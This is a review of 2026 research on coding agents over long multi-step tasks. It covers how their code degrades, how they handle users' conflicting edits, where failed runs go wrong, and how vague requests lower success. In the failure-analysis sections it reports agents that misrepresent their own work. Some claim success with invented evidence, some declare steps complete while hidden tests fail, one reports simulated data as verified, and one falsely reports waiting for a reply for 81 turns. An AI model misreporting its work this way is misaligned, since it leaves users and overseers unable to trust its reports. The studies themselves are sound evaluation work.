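Developers usually make more than one request, so an agent that keeps working on a program has to build on its own earlier design. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. After a problem's first checkpoint, the agent keeps its code but not the earlier conversation. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, then three more languages. An agent that wrote Python's rules into every part of the tool at the start must rewrite much of it.

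None of the 15 models completed a problem from beginning to end. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. This score is strict because each checkpoint includes the tests from earlier ones, so a single early bug can make every later checkpoint fail. A more lenient score counts only the core tests for the new request, which cover behaviour that the specification states or shows. On that score, the average pass rate fell from 64.6% to 35.5% over the course of a problem. Accumulated mistakes may not explain the whole fall, because later requests may also be harder.

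The group also measured two aspects of code quality, erosion and verbosity. To calculate erosion, it weighted each function by the number of independent paths through it times the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with more than ten paths. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, the program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240.

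Human code scored much better. Across 473 open-source Python projects, erosion averaged 0.34 and verbosity 0.19, compared with 0.68 and 0.44 for the agents' code. The agents' code also got worse several times faster per checkpoint than human code did per recorded change, but this comparison is less fair because a checkpoint adds a whole feature and a recorded change may be a small edit.

A trial of instructions about how to work gives little support for the idea that messy code causes the later failures. When Orlanski and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to avoid a list of bad habits, erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of checkpoints at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. Two other models also wrote cleaner code under this instruction, but neither passed more checkpoints. Asking for a written plan first had a similar effect. The instructions raised the cost per checkpoint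 by 12% on average, and in most cases the code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next.

Newer models have barely raised the strict score. On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, which continues the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra has the highest strict score, 16.3%. It passed all the tests at 32 checkpoints, compared with 29 for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5.5 passes the core tests at 74% of checkpoints but all the tests at only 14.3%. The code has become less wordy. Astra's verbosity in its best run was 0.16, below the human average, but its erosion was still 0.56.

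*StaminaBench*, by Sobal, Yang and colleagues (2026), uses much longer chains. The agent builds a small web server that stores and returns data, then receives up to 100 change requests. Each request combines five changes, such as renaming a field or adding a new type of record, and a program generates the tests. The session ends when the server fails a test and the agent can't repair it within the allowed retries. The group tested seven open-weight models (which anyone can download) because a single configuration with GPT-5.5 would have cost about $22,700.

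Without retries, no model lasted longer than 6.2 turns on average, counting the first version of the server as a turn. In OpenCode, GLM-5 lasted 4.5 turns without retries and 57 when it saw the details of each failed test and had two chances to fix the problem. With the same two chances but told only that something had failed, it lasted 10.7 turns. If its chance of success were the same at every turn, the averages of 4.5 and 57 turns would correspond to 82% and almost 99% per turn. This is the same effect of repairs described in the previous section, but here the feedback came from hidden tests, which a developer would have to write first.

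The most common mistakes were data checks that were too strict or too loose, such as accepting an empty value where the instructions forbade it. The instructions stayed in the agent's folder throughout, so it could have reread them. Some sessions ended because of the harness. GLM-5 lasted 57 turns in OpenCode but 15 in mini-SWE-agent, and OpenCode ended 8 of Nemotron Super's 20 sessions because the model called tools during compaction. OpenAI has since given Codex an experimental alternative to compaction, in which GPT-6 Astra keeps notes and can search earlier parts of the session.

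### Longer chains with late-2026 models

The most demanding chains are in a benchmark from November 2026 by Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), *Multi-step SWE*. It has 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps, and each step is a substantial request with its own limit of two to four hours. One task has the agent write an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua and then upgrade it release by release to version 5.5. Another asks it to speed up one part of a cryptography library after another. Nine models attempted every task four times. These are the results for four of them:

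| Model | Runs that passed every step | Tasks completed in at least one of four runs | Individual steps passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18.5% | 31.9% | 56.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 24.6% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 27.5% | 40.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.9% | 15.9% | 36.7% |

The first two columns, pass@1 and pass@4, together show how consistent each model is. Fable 5.1 completed fewer different tasks than Gemini 4 Argon but was much more consistent. Counting only the tasks a model completed at least once, Fable succeeded in 72% of runs and Gemini in 37%. Gemini may therefore suit a developer who can pick the best of four attempts, while Fable may suit one who runs each task only once.

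Successes also cluster within a chain. If Opus 5.5 had a 56.8% chance of passing each step, independently of the others, it would complete an eight-step task about 1% of the time, rather than the observed 18.5%. Across all nine models, agents passed 70% of the steps that followed a success and 14% of those that followed a failure. Inherited bugs are one likely reason, but weak models and hard tasks also produce runs of failures, and the pooled figures can't separate these causes. A test that separates them would have to start each step from correct code, which Zeng and colleagues list as future work.

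Completion rates depend heavily on the kind of change. Fable 5.1 completed 46% of its runs on tasks that involve making existing code faster, but only 1% on version upgrades. In the speed tasks, the library's output must stay the same throughout. In the upgrades, the agent first writes a whole system, and later steps can require behaviour that contradicts earlier requirements.

Agents seldom ran out of time. Only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. In 52% of failed steps, the agent said in its final report that the work was complete and mentioned no problems. Agents often stopped once the public tests, or tests they had written themselves, passed. In one run, Fable 5.1 wrote a web page layout program that passed every public test but sized floating elements wrongly. Two of the public tests covered floating layouts, compared with 22 of the hidden tests.

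### When the user edits the code too

In the benchmarks so far, only the agent changes the code, but in practice people often edit the same files. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng and colleagues, 2026) adds such edits to 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. When the agent opens the relevant code, the test software changes a few lines there and sends a message presenting the change as the user's. The edit looks plausible but conflicts with the task. The group confirmed this by checking that even the original developers' fix fails the tests when applied on top of the edit. The software tries to insert the edit up to three times in a run.

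The simulated user's edits lowered the resolution rates of nine models by an average of 7.7 percentage points. GPT-5.5 lost 1.3 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. MiniMax M2.7 ranked third when it worked alone and eighth when the simulated user interfered, so results from undisturbed runs are a poor guide to how models perform when a user interferes.

Two controls show that the interruption itself had little effect on scores. Seven of the models received edits that helped with the task without completing it. Their average score changed by 0.1 points, compared with a loss of 7.2 points under the conflicting edits. In a separate test on four models, sending the message without an edit changed scores by −2 to +3 points. Editing the code without sending a message lowered the scores of all four.

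Tan and colleagues then examined the runs that failed on tasks the model had solved when working alone. In 63% of these runs, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end. Opus 4.8, by contrast, usually replaced that code, and its most common error was a faulty replacement.

The scoring assumes that the agent should obey the original bug report over the user's latest edit, so an agent that follows the edit fails the hidden tests. A human colleague might point out the contradiction and ask which version the user wants, but the benchmark gives no credit for asking. The edits were also wrong by design, and real users' edits are presumably more helpful in general. The 7.7 points therefore measure how agents handle this kind of conflict, and are weak evidence about the overall effect of user involvement.

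It is unclear whether longer tasks make such conflicts more harmful. The group ran 25 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 25 from DeepSWE, twice each. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost no points on SWE-Bench Pro but lost 10 and 8 points respectively on DeepSWE, a difference of only five and four runs out of 50.

### Whether the newest models still decline

Agents do worse in the later parts of long chains of work. In Multi-step SWE, the share of Opus 5.5's runs with no failed step so far falls from 55% in the first fifth of a task to 19% in the last. That share can only go down as a task continues, so the share of individual steps passed is a better test. It also falls, from 41% to 28% across the nine models. Fable 5.1 passed every step in 17.8% of its runs on these chains, but Kryukov and Petrov (2026) report that it succeeded in 58 of 63 runs on web-programming tasks that took it about five minutes each.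 The tasks and the grading differ, so this is only weak evidence that length explains the gap. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are newer and appear in neither the Multi-step SWE results nor the SlopCodeBench leaderboard.

The firmest findings come from experiments that kept the tasks the same and changed one thing, such as the interface descriptions in LoLBench, the test feedback in StaminaBench or the helpful edits in SWE-Touch. Comparisons between early and late steps are weaker evidence because the steps differ. Models may also have memorised code from the public projects that LoLBench and Multi-step SWE draw on. Memorisation would raise scores, which makes the low results on these benchmarks more convincing, but it could also distort the ranking of models.

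The requests are also artificial. They are usually complete, and an agent can fail the whole chain because of one failed test. In real work, someone would probably notice a bug at the second step and report it before asking for the third. StaminaBench suggests that such reports help a great deal if they are specific.

A reviewer might also reject code that passes every test. Senior SWE-Bench scores the design of a solution as well as its behaviour. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 solved 56.8% of tasks by the basic measure and Claude Fable 5 solved 46.5%. When design also counted, GPT-5.5 fell to 15.9% and Fable 5 to 29.1%, which put Fable 5 ahead.

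## Where failures begin in recorded agent runs

Hidden tests show only that a run failed. To learn where it went wrong, researchers go back through the trajectory, look for the step that caused the failure and classify the mistake. Their findings are the most direct evidence on how agents fail, but they rest on judgments that are hard to check.

### How researchers label a failed run

One method compares the agent's steps with the human fix. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied it to 16,758 runs by seven models in *Coherence Collapse*. A program checked whether the agent had opened the files that the human fix changes, read the right functions and edited them. In 68% of GPT-5's failures on SWE-bench Verified in the SWE-agent harness, the model had edited the right functions but still produced a wrong patch. On PolyBench Verified, a set of tasks in four programming languages, GPT-5 had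 edited the right functions in only 31% of failures, and in 60% it had missed more than half of the relevant files or functions. In five runs on SWE-bench Verified, the agent wrote a patch identical to the human fix and later overwrote it.

This method takes little effort and applies the same test to every run, but it is lenient. An agent that edits half of the right functions counts as having found them, and the average human fix changes only about two, so finding one can be enough. For the stronger models, "right functions, wrong patch" was still the largest group when Kim and colleagues raised the threshold to 70%. The comparison also doesn't show why an edit was wrong.

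To find where a failure began, an annotator has to read the run and look for the decisive error, the mistake that in hindsight determined the failure. The annotator must guess what would have happened without that mistake, because the trajectory records only what did happen. Annotators also know how the run ended, so a mistake may look more obvious to them than it could have been to the agent. *FeatureArc* (2026) deals with this by separating labels for behaviour visible in the run from diagnoses that use the hidden tests. *GameXpert-Bench* (2026) points out that leading models generally don't reveal their full reasoning, so annotators have to work from summaries and actions.

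The cause of a failure is harder to agree on than its symptoms. In *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026), two researchers independently classified 400 failed answers to questions about code. They agreed on what was wrong with the answer in 90.5% of cases and on the underlying cause in 83.5%. Programs have trouble finding the exact step that caused a failure. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best automated method on Who&When, a collection of failed runs by teams of agents, named the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2%.

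The human labels in Who&When are open to question too. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude mark the earliest mistake that led to failure in each of 88 Who&When runs. Claude chose the same step as the human annotators in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. When Claude chose an earlier step, the agents' plan usually already contained the wrong belief, and the agents were only acting on it at the step the annotators had marked. The researchers also found that 26 of the 58 runs in one part of the collection had crashed because a content filter blocked the lead agent. In 25 of these, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The annotators blamed an agent other than the lead agent in 21 of the 25. Some of those agents may have made real mistakes earlier, but the labels have no category for a crash.

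### An early mistake and a late warning

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account of when runs go wrong. They collected runs by seven models in three harnesses on Terminal-Bench and kept the 89 tasks that had runs from all 21 combinations. That left 1,794 runs, of which 1,184 had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people read each failed run in full and finalized its labels. The two agreed closely, scoring 0.83 on the cause of failure, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But both worked from Claude's draft, which may have pushed them toward the same answer.

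The annotators marked three points in each failed run:

- the decisive error, at a median of step 7;
- lock-in, the point after which the agent never got back on course, at around step 12;
- the first visible sign of trouble, if there was one, at around step 16.

The median failed run lasted 27 steps, so the typical failure began in the first quarter and the agent kept working long afterwards. There was often little time for repair, as the median gap between a run's decisive error and its lock-in was one step. (This is compatible with medians of 7 and 12, because the median of the gaps need not equal the difference between the medians.) In 39% of failed runs there was no gap, while in 20% the agent had more than ten steps to recover.

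In the paper's main example, GPT-5 has to build a website inside a git repository, a folder whose history the program git records.

- At step 2, the agent searches for the repository and tries to move into it. The command prints nothing. The agent takes this as success, but it is still in the folder where it started. This is the decisive error.
- At step 6, it runs two git commands to set up a branch, again sees no output, and begins building in the wrong folder. The annotators put lock-in here.
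- From step 7 to step 22, it writes all the pages without seeing an error.
- At step 23, it tries to add the finished site to the repository, and git replies that the folder isn't one.

The kind of command used at step 2 does nothing and prints no error if the search finds no repository, so the agent could not tell from the lack of an error whether the command had worked. Displaying the current folder would have exposed the mistake at step 3.

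The example also shows how much the labels depend on judgment. Git normally prints an error when someone runs it outside a repository, so the commands at step 6 should have produced one. If the harness didn't pass the error on to the agent, the agent had no warning until step 23. If the published example just omits the error, the first visible sign came at step 6. Recovery was arguably still possible at step 23, since an agent that found or created the right repository could have moved the pages there. Lock-in means only that this agent didn't recover in this run. Researchers would have to restart the run from step 23 many times to show that recovery was impossible.

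### Causes, and what agents do afterwards

Zhao and colleagues assigned one cause to each decisive error:

| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Acted on an unchecked assumption | 30.7% |
| Lacked knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
| Ignored or forgot a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Chose a reasonable approach but carried it out wrongly | 8.8% |
| Met an obstacle in the environment | 8.8% |
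| Misread a command's output | 4.4% |
| Continued despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acted before making a basic check | 3.7% |
| Other | 0.6% |

In one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder and tried to use `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights. It got the error "sudo: not found", which means only that the program isn't installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and created the folder somewhere else. Its home folder was the administrator's, so it probably already had the necessary rights.

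Zhao and colleagues group together unchecked assumptions, neglected requirements, misread output, ignored evidence and premature actions. In each case, the agent had the information it needed, or could have got it, and used it badly. This group accounts for 58% of failures and was the largest in all 21 combinations of model and harness. The researchers conclude that agents more often fail by misusing information than by lacking ability. The two are hard to separate, though, because knowing which assumptions to check is itself an ability, and a better model might have realised that a command with no output proves nothing.

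After lock-in, most agents kept going:

| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of all steps after lock-in | Median steps remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs checks that can't change the result | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Gives up quickly | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repeats the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claims success with invented evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

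Agents invented evidence at some point in 26% of failed runs, including runs that also showed other behaviours. In 84% of those cases, they started at or after lock-in, so inventing evidence was usually a reaction to failure rather than its cause.

Mistakes were also common in runs that succeeded. Agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of them, and the median recovery took 5 steps, compared with 12 for the unsuccessful attempts in failed runs. Error signals were about equally common in successful runs (74%) and failed runs (72%). Agents reacted to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, but they did so before recovery became impossible (lock-in) in only 37% of failed runs. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because a reaction at any step counts in a successful run, while only reactions before lock-in count in a failed run, where the first visible sign often came after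 lock-in.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a second model could catch failures as they happened. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the opening steps of 600 runs, half of them failures, without seeing the outcome, and judged whether each run had already passed lock-in. 82% of its flags were correct, but it detected only 18% of locked-in runs when given just the task's name and 29% when also given the main requirements. At best it flagged 8.7% of failures before lock-in. The requirements helped most where the agent had ignored one, raising detection from 3% to 22%, because a monitor needs the user's requirements to detect that something is missing.

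Even these modest figures may overstate how well the monitor detected failing runs, since it may have been detecting difficult tasks instead. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) raises this problem for monitors in general and compares repeated runs of the same model on the same task. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the monitor wrongly flagged only 2–3% of early excerpts from successful runs. This low rate is reassuring but not conclusive, because successful runs come disproportionately from easy tasks.

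### Why long runs look like failing runs

Task difficulty also makes run length a misleading sign of failure. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 agents (pairings of 8 harnesses and 14 models) on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Every agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But agents also take more steps on hard tasks, which they fail more often. To account for this, the paper compared runs of the same task, using the 416 tasks that some agents solved and others did not. In this comparison, successful runs were longer, averaging 44.0 steps against 39.6 for failed runs, and they were longer on 63% of the tasks.

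An invented example with two agents and three tasks shows how both results can be true:

| | Careful agent | Hasty agent |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 30 steps, succeeds | 20 steps, succeeds |
| Medium task | 60 steps, succeeds | 40 steps, fails |
| Hard task | 90 steps, fails | 60 steps, fails |
| Average length of successes | 45 steps | 20 steps |
| Average length of failures | 90 steps | 50 steps |

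Each agent's failed runs are much longer than its successful ones because the failures are on harder tasks. Only the medium task has both a success and a failure, and its successful run is longer.

The comparison within each task doesn't show that more steps help, because it is between different agents, and stronger models may both work longer and do better work. Repeated runs by one agent on one task would separate the effect of more steps from that of a stronger model, but Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run per agent on each task. They do show that the length of a run is a poor reason to stop an agent.

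How agents used their steps was more informative. Those that read more before their first edit solved more tasks (a correlation of 0.68 across the 19 agents), and those that edited heavily in their first ten steps solved fewer (−0.78). On one Django task, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 took almost the same number of actions in the same harness (37 and 36), but Claude made one edit to the source code and solved the task, while GPT-4 produced 28 syntax errors and failed. But each agent tended to work the same way on small and large changes, so early reading may be a sign of a good model rather than the reason it succeeds. One agent solved 78% of the tasks with almost no testing.

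### Twelve small fixes and the effect of the harness

Of the 500 tasks, 55 were not solved by any agent, and 12 of those require changing at most ten lines in a single file. Human reviewers had estimated that each of the 12 would take less than an hour, and four of them less than 15 minutes. Mehtiyev and Assunção studied the best agents' runs on these tasks. The agents found the right file in all 12 cases and edited it in 10.

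In one task, the plotting library matplotlib doubles a figure's resolution for high-density screens. Saving the figure stores the doubled value and loading it doubles that value again, so the resolution grows with each save and load. The human fix restores the original value before saving, in three lines. The agent instead tried to prevent the doubling and edited four files that handle the display. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute 10 of the 12 failures to agents misjudging which part of a program a problem belongs to in this way. In one of the other two, an agent abandoned a correct fix, and in the other, an agent didn't know the right commands in the typesetting language TeX.

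Some of the 12 tasks may be unfair, not just difficult. OpenAI's engineers reviewed Verified tasks that o3 had trouble with and found serious flaws in most of them, and tasks that no agent solved are likely to include more such cases. In one of the 12, the agent seems to have made the fix proposed in the bug report, but the developers had chosen a redesign.

The same runs also give evidence of how much a harness's built-in instructions matter. SWE-agent's instructions are about 350 characters long, while OpenHands's are about 5,600 and include a prescribed workflow. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.6% of tasks in SWE-agent and 53.0% in OpenHands, a gap of 19.4 points. The gap was only 3.8 points for its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, which did a similar amount of testing in both harnesses. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that stronger models depend less on such instructions.

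That is plausible, but the two harnesses also provide different tools, so neither gap measures the effect of wording alone. The result may not hold for long sessions, since the harness greatly affected how long GLM-5 lasted on StaminaBench.

### Warnings that agents did not act on

Many agents fail after receiving evidence of their mistake. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, including the 88 from Who&When. In 68 runs (72%), an observation or message contradicted the mistake before the run ended. Agents acted on this evidence in only 7 of the 68. In 41, an agent received the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent assigned to check a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

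*Strained Coherence* (2026) precisely defines this last pattern for coding agents. The agent states that two things conflict, then acts as though it had settled the matter, without gathering more information, arguing for one side or changing its plan. An observer can recognise this from the run alone, without knowing the correct answer.

Wang, Wen and colleagues also describe a run in a simulated software company, where an agent has to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where a repository is. The agent renames its own account "Alex Turner", sends the question to someone else and then reports for 81 turns that it is waiting for a reply. The mistake was visible on its screen twice.

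An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, and agents changed course in some way in 34. None of these responses fully removed the error. Agents typically made a new plan but kept the false belief behind the old one, and soon got stuck again.

Most of the runs behind these figures involved answering questions, not writing software, and Claude labelled them without a systematic human check. The researchers studied only failed runs. Agents may ignore contrary evidence in successful runs too, so the 72% does not measure how much harm ignoring it does. Zhao and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and found that successful agents reacted to warnings more often, though their measure favours that result.

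### Whether longer tasks fail differently

Longer tasks could change the kinds of mistakes agents make as well as the number. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in web browsers, computer terminals, databases and a robot simulator by inserting steps or joining several tasks together. They ran GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 more than 3,100 times and used a language model to classify the failures.

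GPT-5-mini's success rate on the robot tasks fell from 93% at the shortest length to 41%, 26% and then 7% as the tasks grew longer. Under the half-life formula, a fall from 93% to 41% would require a task about 12 times as long, but the researchers describe the added length as small. The extra steps probably made the tasks harder as well as longer.

The researchers conclude that planning errors and memory failures become dominant as tasks lengthen, but they published breakdowns only by task type and model, not by length. Planning errors were the most common overall, at 65% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 47% of Claude's. On terminal tasks, which are closest to coding, 25% of GPT-5-mini's failures occurred because information no longer fitted in the context. Claude's most common problem on these tasks, at 44%, was an unexpected change or error in the environment, such as a failed command that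 it didn't notice.

Agents seem to have rarely forgotten an instruction that was still in the context. Such forgetting and wrong assumptions together accounted for about 2.5% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 4.4% of Claude's, though these numbers are rough because the paper's charts do not fully agree. The shares also depend heavily on how each study defines its categories. Zhao and colleagues attributed 31% of failures to wrong assumptions alone, but a failed command that the agent takes for a success could count as a wrong assumption in one study and as an environment error in the other.

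### Newer models and a list of failure types

Most of these runs come from models that companies have since replaced. Zhao and colleagues used GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and other models from that period, and the strongest model in Mehtiyev and Assunção's data is Claude Opus 4.5.

Newer models still fail to check their work properly. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements*, tested 12 models, including GPT-6 Astra, on 61 tasks in which a simulated user adds requirements and reports failures. In 75% of the runs that ended in failure, the agent either skipped a relevant check of what the user would do or tested something else in its place. For example, an internal routine might pass the agent's own test while the running program still used the old code. Even with the user's reports, agents that failed a stage got everything working within two further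 attempts only 15.4% of the time.

Agents also still struggle with larger systems. Peng and colleagues attributed more of the failures on LoLBench to finding the right code than to any other phase. In *CrossSWE* (2026), where each task spans several repositories, the most common failure for all five models was a mismatch between repositories, such as incompatible interfaces. The mix of failures varies by model, and Claude Opus 5 had no dominant type in *GameXpert-Bench*.

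The list below combines the main types from these studies. The examples of a missed requirement and a forgotten instruction are illustrations from Wang, Bai and colleagues.

| Type of failure | Example | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong assumption | The agent takes "sudo: not found" to mean that it lacks permission | 31% of failed terminal runs (Zhao and colleagues) |
| Missed requirement | Told to change permissions on all files except the user's own, the agent changes every file | 15% of failed terminal runs, including forgotten requirements (Zhao and colleagues) |
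| Incomplete search of the code | The agent changes one function but never finds another that needs the same change | For GPT-5, 11% of failures on SWE-bench Verified and 60% on PolyBench Verified (Kim and colleagues) |
| Unverified claim of success | The agent tests an internal routine and reports that the feature works, but the program still runs the old code | Missing or misdirected check in 75% of failed runs (Feng and colleagues) |
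| Unacted-on warning | The agent notes that its data are simulated and reports them as verified | 63% of failed runs by teams of agents (Wang, Wen and colleagues) |
| Forgotten instruction | Told at the start to leave system files alone, the agent later deletes one | No separate figure; at most a few percent where the instruction was still in the context (Wang, Bai and colleagues) |

The shares do not add up to 100% because the studies used different tasks and one run can show several types of failure. The studies also counted failures differently. Zhao and colleagues attributed only 4% of failures to ignored contrary evidence, compared with 63% in the table, because they counted a run only if ignoring the evidence was the decisive error. If an agent starts from a wrong assumption and later overlooks a warning, they count the run under "wrong assumption", while Wang, Wen and colleagues count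 it under "unacted-on warning".

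## Experiments that reword or shorten the request

A recorded run can show where an agent went wrong, but not whether a better request would have prevented the mistake. Researchers test this by giving agents the same task with different requests. Many early experiments changed the style of the request and the information in it at the same time. Recent experiments on software tasks vary the two separately, and most of the drop in performance comes from missing information.

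### Short exercises and richer descriptions

Research on prompt wording began with models that answer in a single reply, without tools. Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts and found that accuracy could change by up to 76 percentage points. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) reviews later tests on short programming exercises. Mastropaolo and colleagues reworded the comments that GitHub Copilot turns into code without changing their meaning. Copilot's output changed in nearly half of cases, though different code can still be correct. *NLPerturbator*, which imitated 18 kinds of variation in real developers' writing, reported drops in performance of up to 21.2%.

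Vague and contradictory descriptions also cut success sharply. In *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025), the small model CodeLlama-7B solved 31.9% of exercises with the original descriptions, 20.3% with ambiguous ones, 19.6% with incomplete ones and 13.6% with contradictory ones. These edits changed the information in the descriptions, so the results provide little evidence about the effect of style.

Akli and colleagues tested whether richer descriptions make models less sensitive to changes in the description. They compared HumanEval, a set of 164 exercises with descriptions of about 231 characters, with 1,055 contest problems from LiveCodeBench. A contest problem has a full description, limits on the input, a required format and worked examples, and these parts often repeat the same facts. The researchers changed each description in three ways, and ten models answered each version once. The table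 shows the average change in success, in percentage points.

| Change to the description | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| One requirement removed | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Vaguer words and names | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Typos and formatting noise | about −1 | −0.4 |

One contest problem shows how repetition in a problem statement can help a model. It asks for the smallest possible sum of n distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to k. The altered version omits "distinct positive", so for n = 5 and k = 4, five ones would seem to be a valid answer, with a sum of 5. But the worked example still gives 18 for these values, so a model that checks its reading against the example can recover the missing condition.

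Repetition is probably not the whole explanation. CodeLlama-7B solved only 8% of the contest problems to begin with, so its score could not have fallen by 12 points. But stronger models, whose scores had more room to fall, also lost less on the contest problems than on HumanEval. When a requirement was missing, Claude Sonnet 4 lost 9.7 points on HumanEval and 1.5 on LiveCodeBench, where it had started at 51%.

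The paper's title refers to a more surprising claim, that a vaguer description can help by removing details that remind a model of the wrong solution. With vaguer wording, the average model solved 41 contest problems it had previously failed and failed 43 it had previously solved. The researchers point to 69 problems that improved for at least two models. But if the 411 improvements across all models had fallen at random among the 1,055 problems, about 58 would have improved for at least two models. When requirements were removed, chance would produce about 32 such problems, and the study found 27. Some individual cases look convincing, but the totals are close to what chance would produce.

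### What real requests leave out

A coding agent can read the project and run its tests, so results from single replies may not carry over to agents. In *RealSWE*, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison using agents. They first measured how developers write, based on the opening request of each session in SWE-chat, a public collection of recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. They discarded more than half of the relevant requests, mostly because another program had written them, and compared the remaining 718 with 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro.

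GPT-5.4 sorted the content of each text by type. The types for bug reports were the failure, the desired behaviour, steps to reproduce the failure, environment details (such as the operating system) and additional information. The types for feature requests were the feature, the motivation for it and additional information.

Developers stated only the problem or feature, sometimes with additional information such as a link, in 88% of the real requests but only 7% of the benchmark descriptions. Just 5% of real bug reports stated the desired behaviour, compared with 74% of those in the benchmarks. Most real requests (87%) were casual, while most benchmark descriptions (94%) were formal. The real requests still averaged 1,427 characters, perhaps because people paste in error messages.

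These figures cover only the first message of each session. A developer who leaves out the desired behaviour at first may describe it in a later message, so agents in real use often learn more than one would expect from the 5% figure.

To test whether the difference matters, Kim, Gwon and colleagues chose 381 tasks from the two benchmarks (192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests) and divided each description into its types of information, so that they could include or omit each type. They had to add the environment details themselves for about a quarter of the 403 candidate tasks. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the text in the casual, direct style of real requests but left code, error messages and file paths unchanged.

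The realistic version of a task describes the failure or feature and, in roughly a quarter of cases, includes more information. One complete request reads, "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command." Another is to fix an error that a documentation tool reports when two glossary terms differ only in capitalization, but it doesn't specify whether the tool should treat them as one term or two.

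Seven models attempted each version three times in mini-SWE-agent, with a limit of 100 steps per run:

| Model | Original description | Realistic request | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 |
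| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 |

With the realistic requests, scores fell by an average of 6.4 points, or about 14% of each model's original score. They fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on feature requests. Six of the seven models also cost more per task, by about 6% on average. The agents seem to have explored a little more without making up for the missing information.

The ranking also changed. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, passing Qwen3.7 Plus, which costs about two and a half times as much per task. The change in ranking is weaker evidence than the overall drop, because only 1.7 points separated the models in second to fifth place on the original descriptions, so a small change was enough to reorder them. The paper reports a significant shift between MiMo V2.5 Pro and Qwen3.7 Plus (p = 0.04), but seven models form 21 pairs, and one such result by chance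 would not be surprising.

### Removing one type of information at a time

The realistic requests differ from the originals in both style and information. To separate the two effects, Kim, Gwon and colleagues tested four of the models on bug reports that they changed in steps. They first rewrote the description in a casual style, keeping all the information, and then removed one type of information after another. The table shows averages across the four models.

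| Version of the bug report | Resolution rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Original description | 56.2% | |
| Same information in a casual style | 56.2% | 0.0 |
| Additional information removed | 54.5% | −1.7 |
| Environment details also removed | 55.2% | +0.7 |
| Steps to reproduce also removed | 54.4% | −0.8 |
| Desired behaviour also removed | 46.4% | −8.0 |

Changing the style made no difference on average. Removing the next three types of information lowered scores by 1.8 points in total, and none of those steps significantly lowered any model's score. Removing the desired behaviour lowered every model's score by between 7.1 and 8.9 points, and all four drops were significant.

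The desired behaviour was removed last, so removing it might have caused a loss only because everything else was already gone. To check this, the researchers added the desired behaviour to five different combinations of the other types, using each of the two DeepSeek models. Adding it helped in all ten comparisons, by 6 to 10 points.

For feature requests, the casual style lowered scores by an average of 1.8 points, which was not significant. Removing the motivation lowered them by an average of 3.4 points, but DeepSeek V4 Flash was the only model with a significant drop by itself. The smaller effect makes sense because someone who asks for a feature has already described the desired behaviour.

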